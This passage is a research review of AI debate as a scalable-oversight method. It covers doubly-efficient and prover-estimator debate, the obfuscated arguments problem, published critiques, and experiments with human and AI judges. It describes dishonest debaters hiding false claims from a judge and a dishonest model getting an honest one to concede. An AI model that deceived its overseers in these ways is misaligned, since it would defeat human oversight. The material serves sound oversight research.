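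In a small test with handwritten digits, two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, a simple image classifier. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the players chose them. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong one. Lying was harder when the liar had to commit to one answer, which prevents the players from converging.

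### Honest debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem alone would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The protocol also lets the participants question separate copies of each debater that haven't seen the conversation, which makes it harder for a debater to keep a false story consistent.

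Human judgements can vary, so in another protocol the debaters state probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because she thinks it is flawed. She says a human rater would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

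For this to work, the conclusion must not be too sensitive to individual judgements. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows as K² and does not depend on the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million judgements even for K = 1, though a tighter analysis might reduce this.

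The main assumption is that the debaters can write out an argument that people could fully check given enough time. The guarantee doesn't cover a correct answer that a model reached in a way nobody could check, even with unlimited time.

### When nobody can find the mistake

Debaters can avoid writing out a whole argument by expanding only the disputed part, but this creates the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test tells Bob the number is not prime, but neither debater can find its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he has to pick a range, he will probably pick wrongly, and Alice can divide that range again.

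*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. He now estimates how likely each claim is to be false, and no longer has to find the mistake. In this example, he gives each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice must then choose a range and say whether his figure is too high or too low. If she said "too high" and we could look inside the range, she would gain 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where there is no factor and lose 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she would gain nothing.

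In the full protocol, the debate continues inside the range Alice chose. She earns a reward whenever she correctly predicts how Bob's next estimates will conflict with his last ones, and in the final round, human judgement replaces his estimates. Bob's probabilities must be indistinguishable from the truth, on average, under any test Alice can run. This requirement resembles conversation calibration, but it protects against every pattern Alice could exploit, not only those in her latest message. The computation needed to produce such probabilities includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of claims per round. For ten claims, that factor exceeds a billion.

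The protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable. If each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If an argument fails whenever any one of its steps does, ρ equals the number of steps.

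With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover with a stable argument and the ability to answer every subclaim earns an expected reward of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Against a suitable estimator, any prover earns at most

Pr(correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where Pr(correct) is the share of questions it answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. So answering correctly pays better than lying. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the honest prover's minimum is 1/64, and a prover who is right half the time can earn at most 1/128 plus the margin. The estimator's half of the guarantee doesn't need stability, so a prover with an unstable but correct argument may lose, while a false argument does not gain from being obscure.

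Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after an error in an earlier version undermined the main theorem. Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator never has to defend an opposing answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover protocols for the same kind of problem, with no second debater to disagree with.

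### Is debate a special case of agreement?

Nayebi describes debate as a case of exact agreement between two agents without a common prior, where the permitted gap ε and chance of failure δ are both zero. The agents must agree on the answer to be verified, or on one bit of it per task. The requirement that their expected values match replaces the judge.

This mapping captures some similarities. In both settings, two parties exchange messages about a question, may start from different views, and need a protocol that finishes in reasonable time. The mapping also fits the outcome Irving and colleagues hoped for, in which both debaters tell the truth.

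But it omits the judge's task. Agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a successful debate. Debaters who assert the same wrong answer satisfy the requirement to agree, but the debate has failed. The debate succeeds without agreement if Alice insists on her false count of primes until the judge checks the last number and rejects her count. Nayebi's agents also follow a cooperative protocol, whereas a debater may say whatever helps it win.

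The mapping doesn't transfer Nayebi's bounds to debate either. The upper bound contains the term 1/(ε²δ²), which is infinite when ε and δ are zero. The lower bounds apply to agents who have to agree, and debaters don't have to.

Nayebi's direct criticisms of debate do not depend on the mapping. One is that doubly-efficient debate excludes problems that a model can solve efficiently but cannot explain in a form people can check. Another is that debate requires correct and unbiased human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had themselves listed both limitations as open problems in 2023.

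### Can an assigned disagreement be evidence?

Konigsberg, who denies that language models have beliefs, also objects that two models in a judged debate disagree because someone instructed them to, whereas opposing lawyers may read the evidence differently. If a developer assigned the sides by tossing a coin, one model's arguing for "prime" is indeed no evidence that the number is prime.

A debater's arguments can still be evidence. If a debater says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a judge can multiply the two numbers without asking what the debater believes or why it chose that side. A failure to find an objection can also be evidence. Suppose a debater assigned to attack an answer finds a convincing objection to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A judge who initially gives the answer a 50% chance of being right, and then hears no convincing objection, should raise that to 0.45/(0.45 +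 0.10), or about 82%.

Konigsberg accepts that debate may produce considerations that a single model would not, but calls this a weaker resource than real disagreement. It is certainly weak when the judge has nothing to check. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if neither side can reveal the coin.

### Human and AI judges of assigned debates

Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate. In those experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, with no opponent to correct it.

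Carro and colleagues made a similar comparison. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft, with ten pairs of opposing statements on each. In the main debate condition, each human judge chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

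As the first section reported, debate raised the human judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points, to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few, the difference between 57.6% and 48.8% is within sampling error, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. There is stronger evidence that debate corrected some mistakes than that it made people reliable judges.

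The results for AI judges were mixed. These five judged the debates without any instruction about what to believe.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But the five larger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had little to correct, and all ended up far more accurate than the human judges.

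Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to adopt a true or false general belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then significantly raised the accuracy of two of the five judges, GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. The claim in the paper's title, that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, is therefore too sweeping. However, the judges may have been following the instruction to hold a belief, so their answers are an imperfect test of whether they changed their minds.

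When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 acting as judges had to reach a consensus after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges started with the true general belief. Accuracy on those panels fell from about 93% to 82%. Over all panels, a simple vote was right 53.8% of the time. After the debate, voting raised human judges' group accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, while discussion barely changed their individual accuracy.

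### Letting debaters agree

Critics can help a judge without having to disagree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a critic could endorse or reject it. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for an answer it would have rejected.

The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Debate improved this score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of the three gained only about 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims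 instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable gain, so most of the benefit came from a single critique.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* by letting debaters concede. Two models start with different answers, one of them right, so a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. In each round, the models identify the point their disagreement depends on, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. On difficult expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with a standard debate in which neither model could concede.

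If the judge accepts any answer the models agree on, its accuracy is approximately

Pr(both right) + q · Pr(still disagree),

where q is the chance that it picks the right answer when they disagree. Without concessions, its accuracy is just q. Allowing concessions therefore helps when the models' agreements are right more often than q. Suppose q is 55%, the models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases and on the wrong one in 20%, and they stay divided in the rest. The judge is then right about 66.5% of the time. If they agree on the right answer in only 30% of cases and on the wrong one in 40%, this falls to 46.5%.

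Jiang and colleagues call agreement on the wrong answer an "agreement trap". Their theoretical case for concessions assumes that both models are reasonably calibrated and have the goal of finding the right answer. They consider debate and their own method similarly vulnerable to dishonest models, but doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate have guarantees designed to hold against a dishonest opponent. If a dishonest model persuaded an honest one to concede in their cooperative method, the judge would lose the disagreement that could have alerted it.
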